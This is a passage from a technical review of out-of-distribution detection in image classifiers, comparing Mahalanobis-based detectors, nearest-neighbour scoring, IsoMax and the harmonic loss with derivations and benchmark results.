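Detecting OOD inputs is a more direct test of the distance. For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, the distance had an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### Perturbed inputs and combined layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes the image before scoring it. If ĉ is the nearest class, the detector moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance to ĉ:

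$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_{\hat c}(x)\big)$$

It then scores x̂ instead of x. This helps if the change reduces the distance to the nearest class more for ID images than for OOD images. ODIN, an earlier detector, makes a similar change to raise the largest softmax probability.

The other refinement uses several layers. The detector fits means and a covariance matrix at the end of every block of the network, after averaging each channel over the image positions. It then adds up the distances from all the layers, using weights from a logistic regression. Here are the results for the same ResNet, with SVHN as the OOD data:

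| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| With perturbed inputs | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| With combined layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| With both | 3.58% | 99.14% |

Without the refinements, the Mahalanobis distance performs much worse than ODIN. The refinements account for most of the gain, but they add computation. Perturbing an image takes a gradient computation and a second pass through the network, and the full algorithm does this separately for each layer.

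The tuning is a bigger concern. Lee and colleagues chose ε from 11 values and fitted the layer weights on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, with the OOD images taken from the same dataset as the test images. A user who doesn't know what the outliers will look like can't do this. They also tried tuning on adversarial images instead, which they made by slightly altering ID images to mislead the classifier. On some pairs of datasets, detection was almost as good. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4% and FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The AUROC was still higher than MSP's 79.5%.

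*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the layer combination, citing earlier reports that tuning on OOD examples biases a detector towards those examples. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), most later work also uses only the last feature layer.

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) returned to using several layers, but weighted them equally instead of fitting the weights. At each layer, its detector averages each class's normalised features and finds the highest cosine similarity between the input and any class average. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an average AUROC of 95.00% on five OOD datasets, compared with 86.61% for the Mahalanobis distance. This supports using the earlier layers but doesn't isolate their contribution, because the detector also replaces the fitted covariance with cosine similarity.

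### Why the stretch cancels

The covariance matrix is what makes the Mahalanobis distance immune to stretching. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every feature f into Af. The class means become Aμ_c. Every difference f − μ_c becomes A(f − μ_c), so the refitted covariance matrix is AΣAᵀ. The new squared distance is then

$$(f-\mu_c)^{\top}A^{\top}\,(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}A\,(f-\mu_c) = (f-\mu_c)^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(f-\mu_c) = D_c(x)$$

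Adding a constant vector to every feature also changes nothing, because it cancels in f − μ_c.

In the two-class example, class 1 had its mean at (1, 0), and the stretch A = diag(0.1, 1) reversed the Euclidean ranking of the features u = (3, 0) and v = (1, 1). Suppose the training features have a within-class covariance of diag(1, 0.04), or standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 0.2 vertically.

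| | Original network | After A = diag(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance | diag(1, 0.04) | diag(0.01, 0.04) |
| Euclidean distance of u from the mean | 2 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean distance of v from the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance of u | 2/1 = 2 | 0.2/0.1 = 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance of v | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/0.2 = 5 |

In both networks v is the outlier.

The proof requires Σ to be invertible. Σ is not invertible if some entry of the feature is zero for every training image, which can happen after a ReLU. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, but this makes the invariance only approximate.

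The invariance also holds only when the stretch is the same for all images, so refitting the covariance doesn't correct the shifts that vary from image to image or the changes in neighbouring classes described earlier.

### Nearest neighbours instead of Gaussians

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, object to the Gaussian model because the features of each class failed a test of normality at the 5% level. With enough images, such a test rejects normality even when the deviations are harmless, so this result alone doesn't show that the model hurts detection.

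Their alternative, k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) scoring, fits no distribution. The detector divides the feature of every training image by its length and stores the result, z_i = f(x_i)/‖f(x_i)‖. It does the same with the feature of a new input to get z, computes the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector, and sorts the distances. The score is the k-th smallest:

$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

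A small value means many training images are nearby. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

This score changes when the feature space is stretched. Suppose a stored training feature is at (1, 1) and two new inputs are at (2, 1) and (1, 2.5). Their angles to the training feature are 18.4 and 23.2 degrees, so the first input is closer. After the stretch diag(0.1, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1, the angles are 5.6 and 3.4 degrees, so the second input is closer.

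Without the normalisation, the problem would disappear given unlimited data. The k-th distance would then rank inputs by the density of training features around them, and a linear map would not change this ranking because it divides all densities by the same number. But 50,000 images are too few to approach this limit in 512 dimensions.

The detector must also store the training set's features. ImageNet has more than a million training images, and a ResNet-50 represents each with 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, the features take up more than 8 GB, whereas the Mahalanobis detector's class means and covariance matrix take up about 25 MB. Sampling mostly solves this problem. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the features and reduced k to 10, average FPR95 on ImageNet barely changed, from 54.68% to 54.32%. The time per image fell from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as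 for MSP. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.83 milliseconds.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.15% on five OOD datasets, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, including SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%), but it did very badly on LSUN and Places365, which both contain photographs of scenes. On Places365 its FPR95 was 83.50%, against 47.84% for KNN. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 55.47%, barely above chance, while KNN reached 84.37%.

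Normalisation was essential to KNN. It lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in an ImageNet network that Sun and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss, which compares examples with each other. In that network, ID features were longer than OOD features, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Many ID images were therefore far from their neighbours without normalisation.

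### Near-OOD inputs and the relative distance

The Mahalanobis distance is known to be weak at detecting near-OOD inputs. It rescales every direction by its spread, which gives directions that don't distinguish the classes as much weight as those that do.

Suppose the features of a class are Gaussian in 512 dimensions. The squared distance of an ID input from the class mean is then 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. If an outlier is five standard deviations away in one direction but otherwise looks like a member of the class, its squared distance is only 25 higher on average. The detector's AUROC is therefore about 70%, although a detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC above 99.9%.

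Ren, Fort and colleagues (*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, 2021) found this pattern in a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the squared distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of Σ, the uncorrelated directions of the feature spread. The OOD images were clearly farther away in the 120 directions with the largest spread. The CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions contributed much of the total squared distance.

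Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, with overall mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If D₀ is the squared distance to this Gaussian, the score is

$$S(x) = \min_c\big(D_c(x) - D_0(x)\big)$$

Apart from constants, this compares how likely the feature is under the class that fits it best with how likely it is under the training data as a whole.

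The overall covariance is Σ₀ = Σ + B, where B is the covariance of the class means. Stretching the space changes neither D_c nor D₀, so we can stretch it until Σ is the identity matrix. In any direction at right angles to all the differences between class means, the two Gaussians then have the same mean and variance, so that direction's contributions to D_c and D₀ cancel in the subtraction. C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions, so for a CIFAR-10 classifier the relative distance uses at most nine of the 512 dimensions, no more than the softmax probabilities do.

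This removes the noise in the other 503 dimensions, along with anything useful they contain. Suppose class 2 of the small example has its mean at (−1, 0) and as many images as class 1, so that Σ₀ = diag(2, 0.04). For v, D₁ is 25 and D₀ is 25.5, so its score is −0.5. For the mean of class 1, D₁ is 0 and D₀ is 0.5, so its score is also −0.5. By relative distance, v therefore looks like a typical member of class 1, although it lies five standard deviations from the class mean.

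All the benchmarks in the main comparison by Ren and colleagues are near-OOD. For networks trained from scratch, they report the following AUROCs:

| Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Genetic sequences | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

The relative distance beats the ordinary one every time, but on the image datasets it beats MSP by less than one percentage point, perhaps because both scores depend on few directions.

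The gain mostly disappeared in large pretrained networks after fine-tuning on the ID classes. A vision transformer on CIFAR-100 reached 94.42% with the ordinary distance and 93.09% with the relative distance. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes the features that all classes share, leaving less to subtract.

The genetic sequences were an exception, and there the ordinary distance got worse at detection as the classifier became more accurate. In the network trained from scratch, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% early in training to 53.10% at the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

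### Feature lengths and Mahalanobis++

Networks of similar accuracy can give different results with the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein compare two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD images whose makers removed stray ID images. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%. A vision transformer trained with a different recipe, called "augreg", had a lower accuracy of 84.5% but an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

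They trace the difference to the lengths of the features. If the features of a class follow a high-dimensional Gaussian, their lengths must all be close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. This was roughly true in the augreg network, but in SwinV2 the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and some features were extremely long. The spread of individual classes also differed more from the shared covariance in SwinV2. On a scale where zero means perfect agreement, the average deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the augreg network.

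In SwinV2, images with longer features got higher OOD scores, whether they were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short features, so the detector accepted them as ID. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them.

Mahalanobis++ removes the length. It divides every feature by its length,

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

then estimates the class means and the shared covariance from these normalised features, and scores new inputs in the same way. It has nothing to tune. In SwinV2 this reduced the deviation between class spreads from 0.26 to 0.12 and made the features more nearly Gaussian.

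Müller and Hein tested it on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. These are the average FPR95 figures:

| Detector | Original features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

KNN averaged 48.9% and MSP 52.7%. On 30 of the 44 networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the detectors tested. One network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the average gain without it was still about 6.6 percentage points. On NINCO alone, the average gain was 10.9 points, and SwinV2 improved from 58.2% to 31.3%.

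Three networks got slightly worse. Two were augreg transformers, which fits the diagnosis well because their feature lengths were already regular. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Normalisation also fixed a failure on synthetic images that should be easy to reject, such as a single flat colour. The Mahalanobis distance often accepts these images because they activate the network weakly and give short feature vectors. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests of this kind and counted a test as failed if FPR95 was 10% or more. SwinV2 failed ten with the original features and none after normalisation. On CIFAR-100 the gain was similar to that on ImageNet. Average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.52% to 44.13%, although a ResNet-18 only improved from 79.48% to 72.92%.

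These results are puzzling in light of the invariance proof, because normalising breaks the invariance. If a stretch turns f into Af, the normalised feature becomes

$$\frac{Af}{\lVert Af\rVert} = \frac{\lVert f\rVert}{\lVert Af\rVert}\; A\,\frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

The factor ‖f‖/‖Af‖ differs from image to image, so no single matrix relates the new normalised features to the old ones, and refitting the covariance can't undo the change. Rewriting a network this way can therefore change its Mahalanobis++ scores without changing any of its probabilities. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance stays the same, but it detects outliers less well.

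Invariance makes the ordinary distance consistent, but it doesn't guarantee a good fit. The distance is the same in every stretched version of the network, but if the features aren'tGanssian in one version, they aren't Gaussian in any, because a linear map can't make them so. Correcting the fit takes a nonlinear step, such as dividing each feature vector by its length. Müller and Hein did this in the coordinates that training produced, where length happened to be a nuisance, but no theorem guarantees that it is one in other coordinates.

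In principle, a detector could subtract the overall mean and stretch the features until their covariance is the identity matrix before normalising them. The features from two versions of the same network would then differ by at most a rotation or reflection, which does not change their lengths. Comparing this detector with Mahalanobis++ would show how much the network's own coordinates contribute.

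### Using the distances to all classes

The detectors based on class means have so far kept only the smallest distance. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the others. They sorted the Mahalanobis++ distances of each input and found that an ID image typically has one small distance and many large ones of similar size. For OOD images the smallest distance stands out less, so the variance across classes is lower. Their score subtracts this variance from the smallest distance:

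$$S(x) = \min_c D_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c(x)\big]$$

Here D_c uses normalised features, and α ≥ 0 sets the weight of the new term.

An idealised case shows why this could work. Suppose all C class means are the same distance K apart and every ID feature sits exactly on its class mean, as in neural collapse, which features approach late in training. With Euclidean distance, an ID input then has a squared distance of 0 to one mean and K² to the other C − 1, so the variance of its squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². An input equally far from all the means has a variance of zero. Kim and Yoon prove bounds for ID features that lie only near their class means, and also prove that an ID input has a higher variance than an OOD input whose feature is close enough to a right angle with every class mean.

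The variance term is related to the relative Mahalanobis distance. After the space is rescaled so that Σ becomes the identity, moving a feature at right angles to all the differences between class means changes every D_c by the same amount, which leaves the variance unchanged. The variance term therefore depends only on the directions in which the class means differ. MahaVar's score also includes the smallest distance, so it gives these directions more weight without discarding the rest. In the small example, without normalisation, v has squared distances of 25 and 29 to the two class means. Their variance is 4, the same as for the mean of class 1, but v still gets a high score because its smallest squared distance is 25.

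Kim and Yoon tested the score on the datasets of OpenOOD v1.5. The ImageNet figures are averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, and the CIFAR figures are for a ResNet-18:

| Training data | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| | Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% |
| | MahaVar | 88.64% | 44.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 66.85% | 90.68% |
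| | Mahalanobis++ | 82.75% | 70.33% |
| | MahaVar | 83.80% | 68.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 88.12% | 66.50% |
| | Mahalanobis++ | 90.80% | 49.64% |
| | MahaVar | 91.12% | 45.56% |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement over the original detector, and the variance term adds about one percentage point of AUROC or less. On CIFAR-10, KNN still had a higher AUROC, at 91.81%. The variance is a poor score on its own, with an AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet. Adding it to the original distance without normalising the features gave 86.76%, a large gain but smaller than the gain from normalisation alone.

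MahaVar also brings back a parameter, α, that has to be tuned on OOD examples. The best value was 0.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.1 for Swin-B. Kim and Yoon chose it on validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five ImageNet test sets. Tuning on OOD examples probably matters less here than it did for the 2018 detector, because there is only one number to tune and the AUROC gain was larger on NINCO (1.36 points) than on OpenImage-O (0.5 points). Their ratio-based version without α did slightly better than the tuned score on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 88.40% against 88.24%.

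The gain depended on the number of feature dimensions. It was about 1.2 points of AUROC for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which both have more dimensions than ImageNet has classes, but only 0.3 points for ViT-B, which has 768 dimensions, too few for 1,000 class means to all be equally far apart.

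## Making the classifier depend only on distances

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors measure distances in a feature space that the softmax loss arranged without any reference to distance. Another group of methods changes the training instead, so that the network classifies by distance from the start. Each class c gets a prototype p_c, a point in feature space that training adjusts along with the encoder. The logit of the class is minus the distance from the feature to this point, multiplied by a positive scale s:

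$$P(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-s\,d(f(x),p_c))}{\sum_k \exp(-s\,d(f(x),p_k))}$$

The loss is still the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Training adjusts the features and the prototypes together, so there should be no need to fit a distance afterwards. Whether this works depends heavily on the choice of d.

### Squared distance leads back to a linear layer

With squared Euclidean distance, ‖f‖² cancels between classes, as shown earlier. When s = 1, this leaves an ordinary linear layer with weights 2p_c and biases −‖p_c‖². Macêdo and colleagues credit this observation to Mensink and colleagues (2013) and to Snell and colleagues (2017), who used squared distance to learn new classes from a few examples.

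A linear classifier can usually be written as a squared-distance classifier, too. Suppose it has weights w_c and biases b_c, and the prototypes are p_c = ½w_c + a, where a is the same vector for every class. Apart from terms that cancel in the softmax, the squared-distance classifier then has weights w_c and biases −¼‖w_c‖² − a · w_c. If the differences between the classes' weights are linearly independent, as they can easily be with ten classes and 512 dimensions, some choice of a makes these biases equivalent to b_c. Every such softmax classifier is therefore already a squared-distance classifier, so switching to squared distances does not improve the loss.

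A low loss doesn't require a prototype to be near its class, as the two-class example shows. Prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the original network's weights, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the prototype of class 1 coincides with its class mean. After the stretch diag(0.1, 1), the weights are (20, 0) and (−20, 0), so the prototypes that give the same probabilities are at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). But the mean of class 1 has moved to (0.1, 0), which is 9.9 units from its prototype.

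### Taking the square root

Plain Euclidean distance behaves differently because it obeys the triangle inequality. A feature's distance to p_k can exceed its distance to p_c by at most the distance between the two prototypes. This puts a ceiling on the confidence of the classifier:

$$P(c\mid x) \le \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(-s\lVert p_k-p_c\rVert)}$$

A feature reaches the ceiling only if p_c lies on the straight line between that feature and every other prototype. With two classes, every point on the line through the prototypes that lies beyond p_c, away from the other prototype, reaches it, so the class still has no outer edge in that direction. But if there are at least three distinct prototypes and they don't all lie on one line, only p_c itself reaches the ceiling. Each class's loss then has a single lowest point, which never happens when the class's region is a half-space.

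The probabilities now also depend on directions that a linear layer ignores. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and s = 1, the plain-distance classifier gives class 1 a probability of 88.1% at (1, 0) but only 77.5% at (1, 1). A linear layer would give the same probability at both points.

This doesn't mean that confidence disappears far from the data. Suppose a feature moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, given by a vector u of length one. Its distances to all the prototypes grow without limit, but the differences between them settle down, and the probabilities approach

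$$P(c\mid x) \to \frac{\exp(s\,p_c\cdot u)}{\sum_k \exp(s\,p_k\cdot u)}$$

The classifier remains confident if u points much more towards one prototype than towards the others. The highest class probability doesn't approach 100%, as it does with a linear layer, but the classes needn't become equally likely either.

### IsoMax and the entropic scale

In IsoMax, Macêdo and colleagues use this plain distance with s = 10. They also tried the squared distance, but it made training less stable and gave worse OOD detection even when training succeeded. IsoMax needs no change to the encoder or optimiser, and has slightly fewer parameters than a linear layer because it has no biases.

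All the prototypes start at zero. Each feature is then equally far from all of them, so the classifier at first gives every class the same probability. The first updates pull each prototype towards the features of its own class and push it away from those of other classes. With the usual random starting values, OOD detection improved in some cases and got worse in others.

Software libraries normally compute the softmax and its logarithm in one step, but Macêdo and colleagues report better results from computing them one after the other. The two calculations are mathematically identical, so the difference can only come from rounding.

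After training, they remove the factor of 10, which they call the entropic scale, and compute the probabilities with s = 1. The OOD score is the entropy of these probabilities:

$$S(x) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has all the probability. Suppose a feature is one unit closer to its own prototype than to each of nine others. With s = 10, the correct class gets a probability of 99.96%, so the training loss is almost zero. With s = 1, it gets only 23.2%, and the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. The predicted class is the same in both cases.

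Macêdo and colleagues justify this with the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the least committed distribution that fits what is known. High entropy can't improve AUROC by itself, however, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. What changes the order is that different distances dominate the entropy. At s = 10, the entropy depends almost entirely on how much farther away the second-nearest prototype is than the nearest. At s = 1, all the distances contribute. If they differ little from each other, the entropy is approximately

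$$S(x) \approx \log C - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d(f(x),p_c)\big]$$

so an input looks outlying when it is about equally far from all the prototypes. MahaVar later added a similar variance to the Mahalanobis distance.

Multiplying a plain distance by a scale of 10 is the same as making the features and prototypes ten times longer, which most encoders can do without the scale. The scale can therefore change which solution training finds, through the starting values, step sizes and weight decay, but it doesn't let the network represent anything new.

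The value of s used in training seems to matter in practice. Macêdo and colleagues trained a network with s = 1 and then divided its distances by 10. This network detected OOD inputs less well than one trained with s = 10.

### How much of the gain comes from distance

Macêdo and colleagues compared IsoMax with the softmax loss, using both MSP and entropy as scores. The table shows FPR95, converted from the true negative rates they reported, for a 34-layer ResNet. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller images.

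| Training data | OOD data | Softmax, MSP | Softmax, entropy | IsoMax, MSP | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 56.9% | 55.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| | TinyImageNet | 53.7% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 29.8% |
| | LSUN | 48.8% | 46.7% | 23.4% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.1% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| | TinyImageNet | 81.5% | 77.6% | 61.1% | 49.4% |
| | LSUN | 81.6% | 77.6% | 58.6% | 45.2% |

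Most of the improvement comes from changing the loss, and changing the score from MSP to entropy usually adds a smaller gain. Classification accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In Macêdo and colleagues' tests with a network that classified newsgroup posts, IsoMax with entropy raised AUROC by 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points over the softmax loss with MSP.

However, "changing the loss" also includes adding the entropic scale, s, which accounts for much of the improvement. To separate the effect of the scale from that of the distance, Macêdo and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a compact network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, on SVHN with several values of s. With s = 1, where only the distance is new, detection improved somewhat on every OOD dataset. It improved further at s = 3 and s = 10, then levelled off. If they left the scale in place after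 training, the high detection performance disappeared. The experiment is therefore evidence for a distance-based loss, but not for the claim that the shape of the softmax loss is the main reason detectors fail.

They kept s = 10 for all later experiments and describe the method as free of tuning, although the value came from an experiment that measured OOD detection on test data. This is probably a small concern, because larger values gave similar results on every network and dataset they tried.

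### Where IsoMax gained little

CIFAR-100 against SVHN is the weak point in the table. With the ResNet, FPR95 under the entropy score only fell from 82.0% to 79.8%, and with a DenseNet it rose from 75.1% to 76.6%. AUROC improved from 72.7% to 85.3% with the ResNet and from 81.9% to 88.6% with the DenseNet. IsoMax ordered more pairs of images correctly, but many house numbers still had lower entropy than the most unusual CIFAR-100 images, and FPR95 depends on these cases.

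The DenseNet result may be partly chance. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021) repeated the comparison in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* and got an FPR95 of 70.4% with IsoMax and 78.1% with the softmax loss.

The repeat also casts doubt on the earlier error margins. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, Macêdo and colleagues report that IsoMax's true negative rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Macêdo and Ludermir report 9.0 points for what looks like the same experiment. Both figures come from five runs. The averages were close, at 77.1% and 78.6%, so the gain over the softmax loss is not in doubt for this pair of datasets. However, differences of a few points in the original results may well be noise.

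MSP is also a weak baseline. ODIN modifies it by dividing the logits by a constant, called the temperature, and slightly changing each image. Macêdo and colleagues found that IsoMax had a higher AUROC than ODIN on every pair of datasets when ODIN was tuned only on adversarial images. When they tuned ODIN on OOD images instead, it had an average AUROC of 92.7% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with the softmax loss, compared with 90.1% for IsoMax alone. Users would rarely have OOD images for tuning, but the result shows that a softmax network contains more information about outliers than MSP extracts. Applying ODIN to the IsoMax network gave 95.8%, so the gains from the two methods are partly additive.

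Macêdo and colleagues compared IsoMax with the full Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, which uses perturbed inputs, combined layers and tuning on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC on 13 of 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, including all nine with a DenseNet. In eight of the 13, its lead was less than two percentage points. IsoMax was better on all three OOD datasets for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, by as much as 11.1 points on LSUN. The Mahalanobis detector was applied only to networks trained with softmax loss, so the comparison is between two complete systems and doesn't show which loss gives better features for a Mahalanobis distance.

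IsoMax is much faster than the full Mahalanobis detector, which perturbs each input. On a desktop processor, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 took 23.5 milliseconds per image with IsoMax and entropy, and 23.2 milliseconds with the softmax loss and entropy. Perturbing the image took 250.4 milliseconds by itself. On a graphics card, the same three times were 4.1, 3.8 and 15.4 milliseconds. A Mahalanobis detector can leave out the perturbation, so these times show a drawback of perturbing inputs, not of fitting a distance after training.

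Another problem is that the TinyImageNet and LSUN test images came from the collection published with ODIN, whose makers had resized them to match CIFAR. Resizing can blur an image or leave jagged edges, and a detector may respond to these flaws instead of the unfamiliar content. Macêdo and colleagues don't report checking for this.

Their results don't settle whether resizing made detection easier. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 gains were large on the two resized datasets and small or absent on SVHN, which didn't need resizing. We would expect this pattern if resizing helped. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest gain was on SVHN.

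### The harmonic loss

A more recent distance-based loss gets rid of the exponential. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, make the probability of a class proportional to an inverse power of the distance to its prototype:

$$P(c\mid x) = \frac{d_c^{-n}}{\sum_k d_k^{-n}}, \qquad d_c = \lVert f(x)-p_c\rVert$$

The exponent n controls how quickly probability falls with distance. Since d_c^{-n} equals exp(−n log d_c), the classifier is also a softmax with logits −n log d_c. The probabilities depend only on ratios of distances, so if one prototype is twice as far away as another, its class is 2ⁿ times less probable, whatever the unit of length.

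Under the harmonic loss, a feature that lies exactly on its prototype has a probability of 100% and a loss of zero. Cross-entropy with a linear layer approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit, and IsoMax approaches zero only as the prototypes move infinitely far apart. Because the harmonic loss reaches its minimum at a finite point, Baek and colleagues interpret the prototypes as class centres.

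At its exact minimum, the loss fixes the spread within each class at zero but leaves the distances between classes undetermined. When every feature lies on its class's prototype, the loss is zero for any arrangement of distinct prototypes, so stretching the whole space, prototypes included, does not change the loss.

Baek and colleagues found tidier features with the harmonic loss in small experiments. In one task, a network had to decide whether two integers leave the same remainder when divided by five. The internal vectors for the integers formed compact groups with the harmonic loss, but the groups were often elongated with cross-entropy. They suggest that this is because cross-entropy does not reward shrinking irrelevant variation to zero. This is consistent with the fact that a linear layer ignores variation in some directions.

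A single layer trained directly on the pixels of handwritten digits reached 92.49% accuracy with the harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy, but the harmonic prototypes looked like digits. The model had no encoder, so its feature space was the space of images, and this test doesn't show how the loss arranges learned features. A small version of GPT-2 reached a validation loss of 3.146 with the harmonic loss, compared with 3.159 for the standard version, but the two runs used different learning rates.

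These experiments measure interpretability, accuracy and the amount of training data needed, but not OOD detection. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) replaces Euclidean distance in the harmonic loss with other measures, including cosine, Manhattan, Chebyshev, Bray–Curtis and Mahalanobis, and tests them on five image datasets and several language models. Its main comparison covers accuracy, interpretability and energy use, but not OOD detection.

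Cosine distance was the best all-round choice for images, and its accuracy usually matched or exceeded that of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy remained strongly competitive on TinyImageNet, the hardest dataset. Bray–Curtis distance (the total difference between two vectors divided by their total size) and Chebyshev distance (the largest difference in any single coordinate) concentrated the features in the fewest dimensions. It is an open question whether this concentration would help or harm an OOD detector.

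The Mahalanobis results are relevant to IsoMax because Macêdo and colleagues had ruled out this distance for training on the grounds that the covariance matrix is not differentiable. Miller-Golub and colleagues did train networks with it, although it was the most computationally demanding option and sometimes unstable. A theoretical objection is that if training re-estimates the covariance from the current features, stretching the features and prototypes together leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so the loss does not constrain stretching any more than the softmax loss does.

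### What happens far from the prototypes

We can compare the three kinds of classifier by placing two prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and calculating the probability of class 1 at several points. We set s = 1 for both the squared and the plain distance, and use a harmonic exponent of 2.

| Feature | Distance to nearest prototype | Squared distance | Plain distance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
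| (1, 0) | 0 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 100% |
| (10, 0) | 9 | almost 100% | 88.1% | 59.9% |
| (1, 10) | 10 | 98.2% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The point (10, 0) is nine units from the nearest prototype, (1, 0), but the squared-distance classifier gives that prototype's class a higher probability at (10, 0) than at the prototype. The squared distances from (10, 0) to the two prototypes are 81 and 121, and their difference of 40 is ten times the difference at (1, 0). The plain distances are 9 and 11, which differ by 2, as do the distances of 0 and 2 at (1, 0). A classifier that uses plain distances therefore gives the same probabilities at both points, and every score calculated from them, including IsoMax's entropy, is also the same.

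The harmonic probability does fall, because the ratio of 11 to 9 is close to one. Far enough away in any direction, all the distance ratios approach one and the classes become equally probable. The distance required depends on the exponent n. Baek and colleagues recommend setting n to about the square root of the number of dimensions, which gave 28 for GPT-2. With n = 28, the probability is still 99.6% at (10, 0) and falls to about 64% at (100, 0).

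An input close to the prototypes can also get a low probability. The origin is only one unit from each prototype, but all three classifiers give it 50% because it lies on the boundary between the classes. A detector based on the harmonic probability would therefore treat this ordinary borderline input as more outlying than the point at (10, 0).

Even when a loss is built on distances, softmax uses only the differences between an input's distances to the prototypes. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they don't measure how far the input is from all the prototypes. The obvious remedy is to score the input by its distance to the nearest prototype, without converting that distance to a probability.

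### IsoMax+ and the minimum distance

This remedy fails with the original IsoMax. Macêdo and Ludermir tried the minimum distance on IsoMax networks and found AUROCs as low as 50.1%, about chance level. Macêdo and colleagues found that OOD inputs were about as close to the prototypes as ID inputs were to the prototype of their own class.

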